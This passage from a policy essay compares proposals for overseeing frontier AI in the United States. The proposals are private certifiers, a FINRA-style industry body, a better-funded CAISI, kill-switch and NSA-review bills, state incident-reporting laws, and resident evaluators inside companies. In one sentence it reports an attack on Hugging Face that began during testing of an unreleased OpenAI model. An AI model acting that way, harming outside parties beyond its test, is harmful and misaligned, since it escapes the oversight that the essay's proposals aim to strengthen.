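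Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to this kind of exchange in September 2026. He told a House committee that the government should not exempt AI companies from liability, because "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Under Ball's plan, a hospital damaged by a criminal who used a certified model might be unable to sue the developer. Ball could reply that lawsuits come only after the damage, while a private body could prevent some of it. But the exchange benefits the public only if the certification standards are rigorous, and competition between private bodies could weaken those standards, because developers may prefer the least demanding body.

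California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury cases. AB 1405, a California bill from the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also have collected complaints about them. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of the largest developers instead of offering protection from lawsuits in return for them.

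### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single national body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. AI companies would at first submit models to the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it to sell in the United States.

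Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the new AI standards body to start work before the end of the year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). The White House was reviewing a version that Bessent had helped develop. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies should not write the rules for everyone.

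His concern has a legal side, because competing companies that agree on release dates, or on slowing down together, may break competition law. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) explains that the industry would therefore need an act of Congress even for a body it set up itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules, and an AI body would need a similar supervisor. But in September Trump and several of his allies in Congress repeated that they did not want tighter rules on AI.

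### Who checks the checkers

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines the FINRA idea. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official whose dismissal worried Buchanan, co-wrote it. The paper compares an evaluator paid by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies were paid by the banks whose investments they graded, and gave high grades to many investments that later failed. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.

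They also point out that FINRA never had to protect national secrets. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It might discover a new way to attack a power grid, and then have to decide whom it could tell. If an intelligence agency took over the work to protect it, the public would learn less about the results.

The proposed remedy is to separate three jobs and their funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use, and a separate group would carry out the evaluations. This separation would stop a company from paying for the standard it must meet, a conflict of interest similar to the one the Air Force faced with Ramo-Wooldridge.

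Even with separate funding, the government still needs expertise. An auditor checks the company, a licensing body checks the auditor, and a public agency checks the licensing body. An official at that agency must be able to recognise a bad audit. One who can only confirm that the auditor completed the form is doing what NASA called "insight" before the *Columbia* accident. INPO was more effective because it had the NRC behind it.

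Instead of repeating every test, the public agency's staff could independently test a few audited models each year, compare their results with the auditors', and withdraw the licence of any auditor that had missed serious faults. A team like CAISI's could do this, provided the law gave it access to the same versions of the models the auditors examined.

### A stronger public regulator

Congress could also give CAISI a secure legal basis and more money. In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat supports a higher figure. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report,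 puts the funding at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and says that Republicans hope to pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. If that figure is right, CAISI's budget would be slightly larger than UK AISI's.

A larger budget would let the centre test more models, but the companies would still decide which models it saw. Several bills would change that or give another official power to act:

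| Bill | Who would act | Main power | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | The secretary must first find that the risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security Department | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day | Leaves out incidents during structured testing |
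| American AI Security Act | NSA | Review a model for 30 days before release, or 60 with an extension | The developer may go ahead if the government misses the deadline |

As written, the Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, which began during a test with a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside testing. The bill would also rely on the department that contains the depleted CISA.

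The American AI Security Act would give the mandatory review to the NSA, which has the government's strongest hacking expertise. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat who introduced the bill with a Republican, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Trump's order of 2 June instead lets companies share models with the government for up to 30 days, and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But an NSA review would be hard for outsiders to check, as the agency's advice on the DES encryption standard was.

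US states have already made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, describe how they tested new models and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027 and create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

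A Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind the California law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence and let officials check it. The study calls this a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models. A state office that receives an incident report still needs someone who can tell whether the company has explained the incident correctly, as the Cyber Safety Review Board had to do with Microsoft.

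Federal politicians may also override the states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died there. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Companies reasonably complain about having to meet fifty sets of rules. But if Congress removed the state rules and the federal agency then lost its staff or its director, nobody else could take over its work.

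Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, now wants it to replace only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not accepted these changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump.

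### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could watch a model develop over months, read the records of failed tests and talk to the engineers. Such long contact could give them the interactional expertise that a regulator needs. They could also see models that a company uses internally but never releases, which pre-release tests would miss.

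Unlike the NRC's resident inspectors, these evaluators would have no legal right of access. Anthropic and OpenAI have made promises, which they can change. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to grant access, choosing the evaluators itself or through an agency, and requiring them to report serious dangers to the government. It could also move them between companies every few years, as the NRC moves its inspectors, although the companies would want strict protection for their trade secrets.

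### The proposals compared

Each proposal supplies some parts of regulatory capacity more readily than others.

| Proposal | Information | Expertise | Authority | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | First-hand, if officials work beside the builders | Mostly the contractors', unless the state hires its own engineers | Strong over the project itself | Probably more than $100 billion a year to match the largest companies | Low, because the state would judge its own programme |
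| Public laboratory | First-hand on public models only | Builders on the public payroll | None over companies without the utility rules | Depends on the size of its models | High from companies, lower towards its own models |
| Jointly owned company | Through directors and partner governments | Mainly the companies' | Shared among the owners | Hundreds of billions of dollars, shared | Low, because the regulator's government would share the profits |
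| Private regulators | What members must show them | Can pay market salaries | Loss of a certificate, or of the right to sell if the law requires one | Industry fees | Low unless others pay for the standards |
| Stronger public regulator | Compulsory reports and access | Limited by federal pay | Orders and fines under a new law | $20 million to $100 million a year for CAISI in current plans | High from companies, lower from the president |

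A law can protect a public regulator's budget and duties, but it may not protect its leaders from dismissal. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner even though the NRC had a much stronger statute than CAISI has. Private regulators are harder for a president to control but easier for the industry to influence. Ball's plan for several bodies gives some protection against both risks, since neither a president nor a single company could easily control them all.

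The conflict between money and independence is easier to solve. The NRC collects fees from the companies it regulates, under rules set by Congress, and a company cannot withhold them because it dislikes a finding. Congress could fund AI oversight the same way. A 0.01 per cent levy on the $725 billion that the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026 would raise $72.5 million, more than seven times what CAISI received from Congress that year. Congress would also have to let the agency pay above the normal federal scale, or much of the money would go to contractors.
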